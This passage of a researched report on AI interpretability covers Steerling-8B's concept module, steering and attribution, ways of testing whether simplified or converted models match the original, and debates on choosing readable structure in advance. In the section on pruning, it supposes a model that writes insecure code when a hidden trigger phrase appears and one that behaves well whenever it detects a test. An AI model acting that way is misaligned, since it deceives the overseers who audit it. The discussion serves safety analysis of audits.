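| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 87.1% | 85.1% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 88.5% | 84.7% |

The 90% confidence intervals for the exponents don't overlap in either pair, so the exponents differ as well as the coefficients. The concept models' loss falls faster, so this difference doesn't make the penalty grow.

The paper doesn't list the coefficients, so these fits show how the gap changes but not how large it is. Suppose a diffusion model with concepts has a 10% higher loss than an ordinary one at $10^{19}$ operations. By the fitted exponents, the gap would shrink to 5% at $10^{20}$, and at $7.6 \times 10^{22}$, the amount used for Steerling, the model with concepts would have a 7% lower loss. That would mean adding a bottleneck had made the model better at predicting text, which is hard to believe.

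Madsen and colleagues argue convincingly that the fitted line is too steep because the smallest concept models are unusually bad for their size. Every model uses the same list of concepts, so the module takes up 89% of the weights in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling. Steerling's loss confirms this. Extending the line predicts a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72, closer to the 2.61 predicted by a more flexible curve that allows the loss to level off.

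That curve includes an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, which for left-to-right models is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. Both kinds of model were trained on the same text, which is equally unpredictable for either, so the true values should be about the same or slightly higher with concepts. A difference this large suggests that the experiments don't cover enough of the curve to show where it levels off.

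The range of compute budgets is also narrower than the paper suggests. Madsen and colleagues describe experiments across "three orders of magnitude", but the budgets they list for concept models run from $10^{19}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$, a factor of 31. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these, and there is no otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without concepts to compare it with. The experiments are good evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly in small models, but they don't establish that it stays fixed at larger scales.

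The curves are so flat that closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. With an exponent of −0.06, offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 18% more compute, and offsetting a 5% higher loss takes about 2.3 times as much. Steerling's compute penalty is still almost certainly far below the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse models. A model with a penalty that large could hardly have outperformed Llama 2 7B using half as much compute.

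Guide Labs expects the module to take up less than 1% of the weights in a frontier model, but this assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length, and the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. In Steerling's current design, each known concept needs two sets of 4,096 weights, so a million would need 8.2 billion weights, about as many as the whole model has now. The researchers already compress the vectors of the unknown concepts about fifteenfold, and similar compression might work for the known ones.

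### Does readability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also found that four measures of interpretability improved as compute increased in the small models: how well the model detects known concepts, how separate the known and unknown concepts are, concept contribution, and how well the names match the favoured tokens. They conclude that larger models become easier to understand.

Steerling's own results are more mixed. The match between names and tokens peaked near 4 in the first third of training, then settled at 3.73 before the final 150 billion tokens raised it slightly. The overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. The researchers note that this beats the 2.16 they predicted from compute alone, but a second formula, which accounted for model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small models better, gave a prediction of 0.62. Instruction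 tuning then raised the overlap to 2.86.

Steerling's loss on concept detection, 0.002 to three decimal places, is hard to interpret because nearly all the labels are zero. Suppose a chunk has eight of the 33,732 concepts. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. The February announcement has a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2%. This means that, given one text that contains a concept and one that doesn't, Steerling gives the first a higher score for that concept about 96% of the time.

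### Steering and attribution

Guide Labs steers Steerling by adding a concept's vector to the transformer's activations at several layers as the model generates text. In one test, Mistral Small rated the generated text from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 on quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either one is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
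|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after 1.2 trillion tokens | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the final 150 billion | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the writing was worse. The improved version only matched a simple prompt given to the earlier version.

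Before the final stage of training, about a third of the concepts didn't respond to steering at any strength. The concept module alone wasn't enough to make them steerable, because the output layer used their vectors but nothing had trained the earlier layers to respond to them. Guide Labs fixed this with extra training in which it injected concept vectors and rewarded the model for expressing them.

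Suppressing a concept can also make unrelated tokens more likely. This happened to "problem" and "breakpoints" when the researchers subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing from the output, because those tokens had negative scores for that concept. The researchers now lower the scores of only the tokens that a concept favours. In his essay, Adebayo reports that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduced the share of such outputs from 80% to 29%, which would be valuable for safety even though many harmful outputs remain.

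Steerling has an advantage over ordinary language models in showing which words of a prompt affected its answer. Researchers usually measure a word's influence by replacing it with something neutral, but the replacement may never have appeared in an ordinary model's training, so the model can react unpredictably. Blank tokens appeared throughout Steerling's training, so a blank is a natural way to represent missing information.

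The link to training data is weaker. The software converts a passage of output into a vector and searches about 11 billion chunks of training text for similar ones. In a test of the search index, the exact target chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the retrieved text influenced the model. Madsen and colleagues state that they measure similarity, not causation. Guide Labs' February announcement and Adebayo's essay both refer to training data that "drove" an output, which goes beyond the evidence.

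### The transformer behind the concepts

The concept module covers only the end of the computation. About 96% of Steerling's weights are outside it, nearly all in a transformer that is as hard to interpret as any other. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had a concept module and were adding 36 and 59, the module might show that the concept "addition" raised the logit for 95. It wouldn't show how earlier layers separately computed the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, which Ameisen and colleagues traced.

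The choice of labels also limits the module. Atlas labels describe the chunk that the model is writing, so the known concepts are mostly predictions of the chunk's topic and tone, which a user can often see by reading the output. If Steerling gave a misleading answer about a medicine, the list of concepts might well show "pharmacology" and a confident tone, which would be correct but wouldn't reveal why the answer was misleading.

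A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, makes the related criticism that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong for the last step, where changing a concept does change the logits, but it is a fair concern about the earlier steps, because the transformer could compute an answer in some other way and activate suitable concepts at the end.

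Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a logit, and say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. The company's summary likewise calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model", but Adebayo's essay calls it "fully transparent by design". The summary's description is the accurate one. Guide Labs has a commercial reason to prefer the essay's description, because it launched Clarity, a product built on Steerling, in June 2026.

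*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study from outside Guide Labs, tested whether changing internal representations can correct a model's errors, using Steerling and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. It concluded that such methods can't, even when the representations are nearly perfect. In Steerling, it replaced the activations of known concepts with chosen values, which isn't the steering Guide Labs trained the model to follow. It also described all 33,732 concepts as medical, though only about 8% are. The study is therefore limited evidence about steering in general, but its result is what one would expect if the errors arise in the transformer, before the concept module can affect them.

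## How faithful the converted models are

Researchers have six main ways to show that a converted model matches its original. From weakest to strongest, they are agreement on sampled inputs, closeness of the output probabilities, ablation tests, causal scrubbing, exact translation and formal proof. The order is rough, because a weak test on millions of varied inputs can reveal more than a strong one on a single narrow task.

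### Agreement on sampled inputs

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) builds the choice of test inputs into its definition of disagreement:

$$D_{\mu}(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\left[(g(X) - f(X))^2\right]$$

Here $f(X)$ and $g(X)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give for input $X$, and $\mu$ is the distribution the test inputs are drawn from. The same two models can disagree very little under one $\mu$ and a great deal under another.

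A copy can also agree with the original on nearly every token but often give a different whole answer. Suppose the copy chooses the same next token as the original 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that they agree on all of a 100-token output is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To match in full on 90% of such outputs, they would have to agree on about 99.9% of tokens. If errors cluster in difficult passages, as seems likely, a larger share of outputs will match in full.

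A converted model that agrees with the original network on every test may still disagree with it on other inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 10,000 random tests is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003, so after 10,000 tests with no disagreements, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.03% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have about 300 disagreements a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests with no disagreements, and the limit holds only for requests like the tested ones.

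### Closeness of output probabilities

Match accuracy misses some differences that show up in the KL divergence between the original's and the copy's probabilities. If the original gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, "yes" is the top answer for both, but the divergence is 0.31.

However, the KL formula weights each token by its probability in the original, so unlikely outputs have little effect on the divergence. Suppose the original produces a harmful token once in 1,000 tries and the copy once in 100,000, with the other tokens in the same proportions. The divergence is only about 0.004, even though the copy understates the risk a hundredfold.

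### Ablation tests

An ablation test switches off part of the original network. A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is off, and necessary if the behaviour fails when only the circuit is off. These tests are stronger than comparing outputs because they intervene in the computation, but the result depends on how the parts are switched off.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average activation is an imperfect test. If a channel is +1 in double-quoted strings and −1 in single-quoted ones, its average may be 0, a value it never takes inside a string. Freezing it at 0 puts the rest of the network in an unusual state, and the remaining nodes may behave differently than they do in the full model.

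*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives an example of pruned circuits that solve a task differently from the full model. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, every sentence had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. That shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences, so they relied on a shortcut that the full model wasn't using.

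Some nodes also changed roles. One classified questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Drori had set the pruned nodes to zero instead of their average values because this made the circuits smaller, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. A commenter on the post suggested switching off random or adversarially chosen groups of nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient set of deletions.

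### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation by replacing activations in every way that the explanation implies should be harmless. Redwood is an AI safety organisation. The researcher first draws the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The program then works backwards from the output:

1. For a part that supposedly computes some feature, pick another input at random on which that feature has the same value, and use the activation from there.
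2. For a part that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on any random input.
3. Do the same for the parts that feed into the important ones, with new random inputs.
4. Run the network on this mixture and compare its performance with normal.

Suppose a network reads three numbers, and the explanation is that it answers "yes" if either of the first two is above 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), the part that checks the first number can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. The part that reads the third number can take its activation from any input. The network really produces each of these swapped activations, which avoids the problem with averages.

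Redwood tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Its most detailed explanation combined activations from up to 51 inputs and kept 72% of the model's performance. For the induction heads of a two-layer language model, the simple textbook account kept only 35%. Adding other routes for the information raised this to 86%. Just ablating the heads could have confirmed that they mattered without exposing the gaps in that account.

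Causal scrubbing can still pass a wrong explanation when two features always occur together in the data, because the test can't distinguish which one the network uses. One of the method's creators later commented that it had made explanations look bad because they were bad, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. The negative results helped persuade Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Gao and colleagues still think that full confidence in their circuits will require some version of the test.

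### Exact translation and formal proof

An exact translation can be proved faithful with algebra instead of being tested on sampled inputs. The theorem of Huang and colleagues covers every input the transformer can accept, if its layer normalization is linear. But the theorem applies to the program before pruning, which can have millions of lines, too many for anyone to read. For the short program that people read, the evidence is agreement on random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

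Formal proofs can use an explanation directly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as one in which a verifier uses the network's weights and an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The verifier could run the network on every input, but four numbers from 1 to 64 already allow 16.8 million combinations. A good explanation lets it handle many inputs at once, which shortens the proof.

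Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starts, and found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees. Their main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, which accumulate through the network and weaken the guarantee. The guarantee is about the network's accuracy at its task, not its agreement with a converted copy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves agreement for circuits in vision models. Each proof covers a continuous region of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of one image. Neither result is about a language model.

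### Where each method stands

| Method | Main evidence of a match | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Similar loss on text | Rise of 0.0009 for one GPT-2 matrix |
| Removing layer normalization | Similar loss on text | Rise of 0.025 in GPT-2 XL |
| TREPAN | Sampled agreement | 94.1% on heart disease |
| MIPS | Sampled agreement | 32 of 62 tasks |
| Automata from recurrent networks | Sampled agreement and a search for counterexamples | Over 99.9% for the 118-state automaton |
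| Formulas from a graph network | Closeness of numerical outputs | Mean error of 0.466 |
| Programs for attention heads | Substitution inside the model | Perplexity up 16% |
| Cross-layer transcoders | Changing features in the original | Same top token on 50% of hard prompts |
| Bridges | Changing activations in the original | Two channels tested |
| Weight-sparse circuits | Ablation, for sufficiency and necessity | Task loss of 0.15 |
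| D-RASP | Exact translation before pruning, sampled agreement after | At least 90% |
| Transformers designed to print as Python | Exact translation | 100% |

Similar loss is weaker evidence than sampled agreement, because it measures accuracy rather than fidelity. Only the last method guarantees that the version people read exactly matches the original network, and it works only on networks with a special design. MIPS counts as sampled agreement because its Dafny proof covers only the extracted program. Steerling-8B isn't in the table because it has no original to match.

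### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Most of these figures were measured on inputs similar to those used for the conversion. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified models on other inputs. Friedman had also worked on the transformers that can be printed as Python code, but this study simplified ordinary transformers.

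The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The first layer worked out the nesting depth, and the second used it to find the right bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most.
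- They sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the head attend only to the position with the highest score.

With queries and keys reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so anyone who studied the simplified model would have underestimated the original. The third simplification matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

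The reduced queries and keys seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer models that predict the next character of Java code. Agreement fell when the models had to continue JavaScript, PHP or Go, but not when they had to continue more deeply nested Java. The drop was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one attention layer or head at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit could make the mismatch worse.

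Later studies found the same problem elsewhere. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear model to a neural network that predicts California house prices. The linear model matched the network closely overall and for the tenth of homes with the highest incomes. For the tenth with the lowest incomes, its fidelity score fell to 0.289 because the network was far from linear there.

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified a reason that sparse dictionaries and transcoders become less faithful on text unlike their training text. They learn the directions in which a model's activations lie on the training text, but the activations lie in different directions on other text, such as text in another language. In the simplest case, if a dictionary has one direction and the activations turn 30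 degrees away from it, the dictionary misses $\sin^2 30°$, or a quarter, of their squared length.

Lim and colleagues repair this by rotating the dictionary towards the new directions and refitting it, which requires unlabelled examples of the new text but no further training by gradient descent. In their tests, the adjusted dictionary was at least as faithful as a retrained one. The method is useful when a model is applied to a new language, but it can't help with a kind of input that nobody has thought to collect.

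### Explanations that fit equally well

The tests can also accept several explanations that contradict each other. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

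They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

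Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text, using five Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared kept at least 99% of their performance. The search program apparently picked different but interchangeable routes through one mechanism.

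Makou and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing circuits. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each selected component active, instead of only the connections in the circuit. The extra connections raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method instead of the inputs and reached a less reassuring result. It studied GPT-2 Small on a task where the model identifies which of two people received something. Of the 15,840 combinations of published settings it tried, such as how to switch off a component and how to score the result, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act.

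Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Unlike the circuits in the Pythia study, these weren't interchangeable in function.

The headline figure partly reflects differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs disagreed. That is still too many for an audit, though the study covers only one model and one task.

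Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. Classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions, so nobody has to choose between them. By the same reasoning, two explanations of a network that agree on every input are equally good for predicting its behaviour. Drori's two circuits, however, agreed only on the sentences used for pruning. For safety, non-uniqueness is harmful when explanations pass the same tests but make different predictions about new inputs.

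Copies of whole models have a similar problem. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examined copies that an attacker trains on another model's answers. Even when a copy closely agreed with its target overall, slightly altered versions of the copy could give different predictions for individual cases.

### How pruning can hide rare behaviour

Suppose a language model writes secure code except when a certain phrase appears, which happens in one input in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of not containing the phrase. Huang and colleagues' pruning method reduces the readable program's divergence from the original model on a sample of inputs, and also favours shorter programs. If the sample lacks the phrase, removing a connection that matters only when the phrase appears shortens the program without changing the measured divergence. The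 method therefore favours removing the connections that produce the insecure code, and without them the readable program will look safe even though the original model still writes insecure code when the phrase appears.

Pruning is thus worse than an ordinary test that misses something, because pruning also removes the dangerous connections from the program that people inspect. Even a perfect reader of that program would find nothing. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would be especially hard to catch, because more test inputs wouldn't reveal its dangerous behaviour.

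Compressed vision models provide related evidence. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 (cited by Friedman and colleagues) that pruning did most of its damage on a subset of images, which people also tended to find hard to classify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and lists the fidelity of proxy models among the field's open problems.

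### Deploying the converted model instead

Developers can remove this gap by deploying the converted model instead of the original. If pruning has deleted the response to the trigger phrase, the deployed system no longer has it. This is a good solution, and for a small decision tree or a formula it may have almost no downside.

Replacing the original with its converted version is much harder for language models. A circuit that closes quotation marks can't replace an assistant, so the conversion has to cover the whole model. Developers would also have to accept any loss of ability or, with weight-sparse models, use much more compute. If they restore performance by adding the conversion's error terms back in, the deployed model will also include the part that can't be read.

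Pruning rare behaviour can remove a hidden trigger, but it could also remove a refusal to help with an unusual, dangerous request. The converted model therefore needs its own safety tests. GPT-2 XL without layer normalization, for example, did well on most text but failed badly on a few rare sequences.

A company that finds the converted model too slow or too weak will probably keep using the original and use the converted model to explain it. It then needs strong evidence that the converted model matches the original on unfamiliar inputs, where such evidence is weakest.

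## Whether a readable structure can be chosen in advance

A model trained to be readable from the start doesn't have to match an existing network, but its designers must first choose what form its readable parts will take, such as yes/no tests, sparse connections or a list of concepts. If that form doesn't suit the task, the model will be inaccurate or as hard to read as an ordinary network.

### Guessing how the world divides up

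John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong in November 2025 that designers who choose a readable structure in advance will choose wrongly. He thinks the world has a preferred ontology, a way of dividing it into things and properties that fits how it really works. Designers can discover this ontology only by studying the world, or networks trained on it, just as they could draw an accurate map of New York only by looking at the city or another map.

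One of Wentworth's examples is the decision tree, the building block of random forests. In these systems, popular in the 2000s, many trees grown from different random samples of the data vote on the answer. Each test in a tree is easy to read, and trees are in principle general enough for any task, but Wentworth judges that forests are a mess and perform poorly by today's standards. People could find some readable structure in them but, as with neural networks, couldn't see at a glance what the parts represented.

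The verdict on performance holds for images and text but not for tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees, which also combine many trees, generally outperform deep networks on tables. Each test in a tree uses one feature, and whoever compiled the table has already chosen columns that mean something by themselves, such as age or blood pressure, while a single pixel doesn't.

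Wentworth also argues that a wrong guess is hard to correct. Suppose a designer correctly notices that the world has a lot of sparsity. To use this, the designer has to choose a specific penalty and the numbers it applies to. A common choice, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of a network's activations. It equals 3 both for activations of 3, 0 and 0 and for activations of 1, 1 and 1, although only the first set is sparse. It also isn't clear that activations are the right thing to make sparse. If such details are wrong, the trained network will look like a mess, and the designer will know that the guess failed but learn almost nothing about how to fix it.

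### Crude guesses and strong constraints

Leo Gao replied that the evidence rules out the strongest version of this claim. Sparse dictionaries are based on the crude guess that only a few features should be active at once, yet Gao thinks their features are closer to the true concepts than neurons are. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are also based on the guess that each feature should interact with few others, and their circuits are much simpler. Gao would keep adding constraints and checking whether each one makes the model easier to read.

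This answers the point about feedback well, because circuit size is a number researchers can try to lower, not just a verdict of right or wrong. But a smaller circuit doesn't necessarily match the real divisions in the world more closely, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's findings make the advantage of dictionary-style features over neurons less clear.

Another commenter had spent months making a DNA language model easier to read. Many neurons matched known biological patterns. The commenter had also hoped to find one neuron for each of two patterns 22 base pairs long, but instead found groups of neurons, with each neuron responding to a single position in the pattern. The model was readable, but not in the units a biologist would have listed beforehand.

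Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, described the choice as a trade-off. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a formula that makes it easy to state. In simplified form, training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest total

$$L(f) + C\,P(f)$$

where $L(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples, $P(f)$ is a penalty that grows as the model becomes harder to read, and $C$ sets how much readability counts. If $C$ is small, the network will be nearly as messy as before. If $C$ is large, the network loses the freedom to form its own concepts, which is what makes deep learning work, and ends up crippled. Steerling-8B and the weight-sparse models are near the two ends. The concept module seems to cost little but leaves most of the network as hard to read as ever, while sparse weights change the whole network at a very high cost in compute.

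But Ruthenis also pointed out that a constraint hurts performance only if it stops the network from learning something it needs. A correct constraint narrows the search, so it could make a model both more readable and more capable. In a small example, Cranmer and colleagues limited their graph network's messages to the right number of components, which made every force law recoverable and didn't raise the error. Similarly, the two strands of DNA carry the same information in opposite directions, and versions of the DNA model with this symmetry built in trained far more quickly.

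In both cases, the designers based the constraint on what was already known in physics or biology. Nobody has a comparable theory of everything people write about.

Ruthenis worries that if somebody found a constraint that improves performance, companies would adopt it without needing persuasion, perhaps before anyone understood the models well enough to make them safe. Gao doubts that the gain would be large, and expects that even completely understanding a GPT model would improve efficiency less than the same effort spent on ordinary research.

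### Symbols without labels

Wentworth had earlier questioned whether symbolic models are readable at all. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a 2022 post, starts with a small causal diagram. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use the variables' names, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings leaves the model unchanged but makes it much harder to understand. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting a model's variables to things in the world, and that symbolic models make this no easier than neural networks do.

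KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) made a similar point about linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. When a model has thousands or millions of overlapping features, the weights can be misleading, and a feature that should count in favour of an answer may count against it.

Readers of the 2022 post raised several objections:

- **The number of variables matters.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought the title too strong. If a symbolic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is obviously easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable.
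- **Some labels are real information.** The columns of a dataset come with names, so removing them removes content. This is true of inputs, but most variables in a large learned model would be intermediate ones that nobody had named.
- **The procedure is known.** The sprinkler diagram is a Bayes net, and people know exactly which algorithm draws conclusions from it. Discovering that a neural network was running such an algorithm would be a great advance in interpretability, and with a Bayes net that knowledge is free. Wentworth partly accepted this.
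- **Readable mistakes are useful.** A program that detects trees by looking for green pixels will clearly fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that such a program isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because it doesn't track trees.

The last disagreement is mostly about wording. A person who can see that the program counts green pixels can predict when it will fail, which is useful for safety even if the label "tree" is wrong.

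Byrnes returned to the question in 2024, in a discussion with Johannes Mayer under the post *Goal: Understand Intelligence*. Mayer wanted to design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training produce them. Byrnes asked whether programmers would have to write facts such as "tires are black" into the source code, which he considered a hopelessly large job. Otherwise, he argued, a learning algorithm has to work them out, and the result will be a giant collection of entries such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

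Mayer answered that even this would be a lot of progress, because people don't understand the internal structure of neural networks either. General rules might also force the learned model to be tidier, much as programmers make code easier to follow by avoiding jumps from one place to another. Byrnes conceded that the symbolic version would be better, but only slightly. For recognising images, a realistic choice might be between a network with 100 million weights and 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names.

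*Glass box learners want to be black box*, a 2025 post, gives a more theoretical reason to expect such a result. Shane Legg proved that a program that can predict all sequences up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. The post adds that a maximally compressed description looks like random noise, so a short, elegant learning algorithm may still become unreadable as it learns. The post describes itself as speculation, and the point about noise is the weaker of the two, since a designer could leave a model less than fully compressed to make it easier to read.

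An enormous symbolic model with unlabelled variables would therefore help engineers, who could trace a decision, limit the depth of a search or prove simple properties of the code. But someone checking whether the system is planning to deceive its users needs to know which variables stand for the users, and can't learn that from the symbols alone. Labels have become much easier to produce since 2022, because language models can now write and test thousands of them. The tests on individual weights and the 33,732 concepts in Steerling show that this is feasible, and also how often the labels are missing or only roughly right.

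### Addition on a circle

Mayer had a counterexample to Wentworth: a neural network that adds numbers in a far more obscure way than ordinary code does. The task is modular addition, which works like a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, five plus four is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers trained on this task and found that they turn numbers into rotations around a circle. On a clock with $p$ hours the method works like this:

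1. Choose a few whole-number frequencies $k$, and let $w = 2\pi k/p$ for each. Represent $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and do the same for $b$.
2. Combine them with the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for sines.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, added up over the frequencies. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

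For five plus four on the seven-hour clock, a frequency of 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.62. Adding a frequency of 3 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the highest score among the wrong answers to 0.40. This wider gap is why several frequencies work better than one.

In Python, the core of the method is:

```python
for k in frequencies:
    w = 2 * pi * k / p
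    x = cos(w*a)*cos(w*b) - sin(w*a)*sin(w*b)
    y = sin(w*a)*cos(w*b) + cos(w*a)*sin(w*b)
    for c in range(p):
        score[c] += x*cos(w*c) + y*sin(w*c)
```

The ordinary way to write the same function is `(a + b) % p`. Mayer concluded that neural networks are less readable than the alternatives. Byrnes thought the example was unrepresentative, because the ordinary version has no unlabelled parameters and any program that handles real-world tasks would need some.

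The example also shows that translating a network into code doesn't by itself translate its method into one that people would use. The six lines of Python accurately describe the network's method, and every symbol in them has a precise meaning, but a reader who doesn't know the identities may never notice that the code adds two numbers.

Modular multiplication shows what happens when researchers look for the wrong structure. Earlier studies had found that networks trained on it used all frequencies at once, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that the pattern appears when the numbers are put in a different order. On the seven-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

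| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵. This equals 5 modulo 7, which is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, or 7 plus 5. Since multiplication has become addition, a network can use the same rotations as before.

Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer to multiply modulo 113. No frequency stood out when the numbers were in their usual order, and none of the 512 MLP neurons was tuned to a single frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers as successive powers of a fixed number, four frequencies stood out and 496 neurons were each tuned to one. The same kind of structure appeared for ten different moduli and in about 80% of training runs from different random starts.

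This supports Wentworth. In the wrong order, the network looked like noise, and little suggested which order was right. A designer who had required the network to use only a few frequencies in the usual order would also have ruled out the solution it learned, so even a sound idea like sparsity can be harmful when applied to the wrong quantities. However, once Nguyen had the right guess, the evidence for it was overwhelming. The guess came from knowing that the task was multiplication, and most of what a language model does offers no such clue.

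### Many good models for the same data

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that designers can often choose a readable form in advance without losing performance. Her argument starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the observation that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance is close to the best.

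*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, used to predict whether a borrower will default. FICO released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organisers assumed that no accurate, readable model existed.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with 8 layers | 72.2% |
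| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| One decision tree with 7 leaves | about 72% |
| Sum of separate scores for 11 features | 72.4% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

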